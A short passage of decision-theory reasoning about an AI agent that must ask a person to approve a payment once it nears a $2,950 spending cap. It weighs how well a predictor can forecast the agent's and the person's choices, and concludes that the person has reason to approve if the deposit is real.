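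If the agent had already spent $2,950, it would have to ask a person. The predictor would then need to have forecast both the agent's decision and the person's, and the person's is harder to forecast because nobody can run a copy of the person. But even if the predictor were barely better than a coin toss, the threshold would rise only to about 5%, and two-thirds of the requests in this group are genuine. The person would therefore have good reason to approve the payment, provided the deposit is real.
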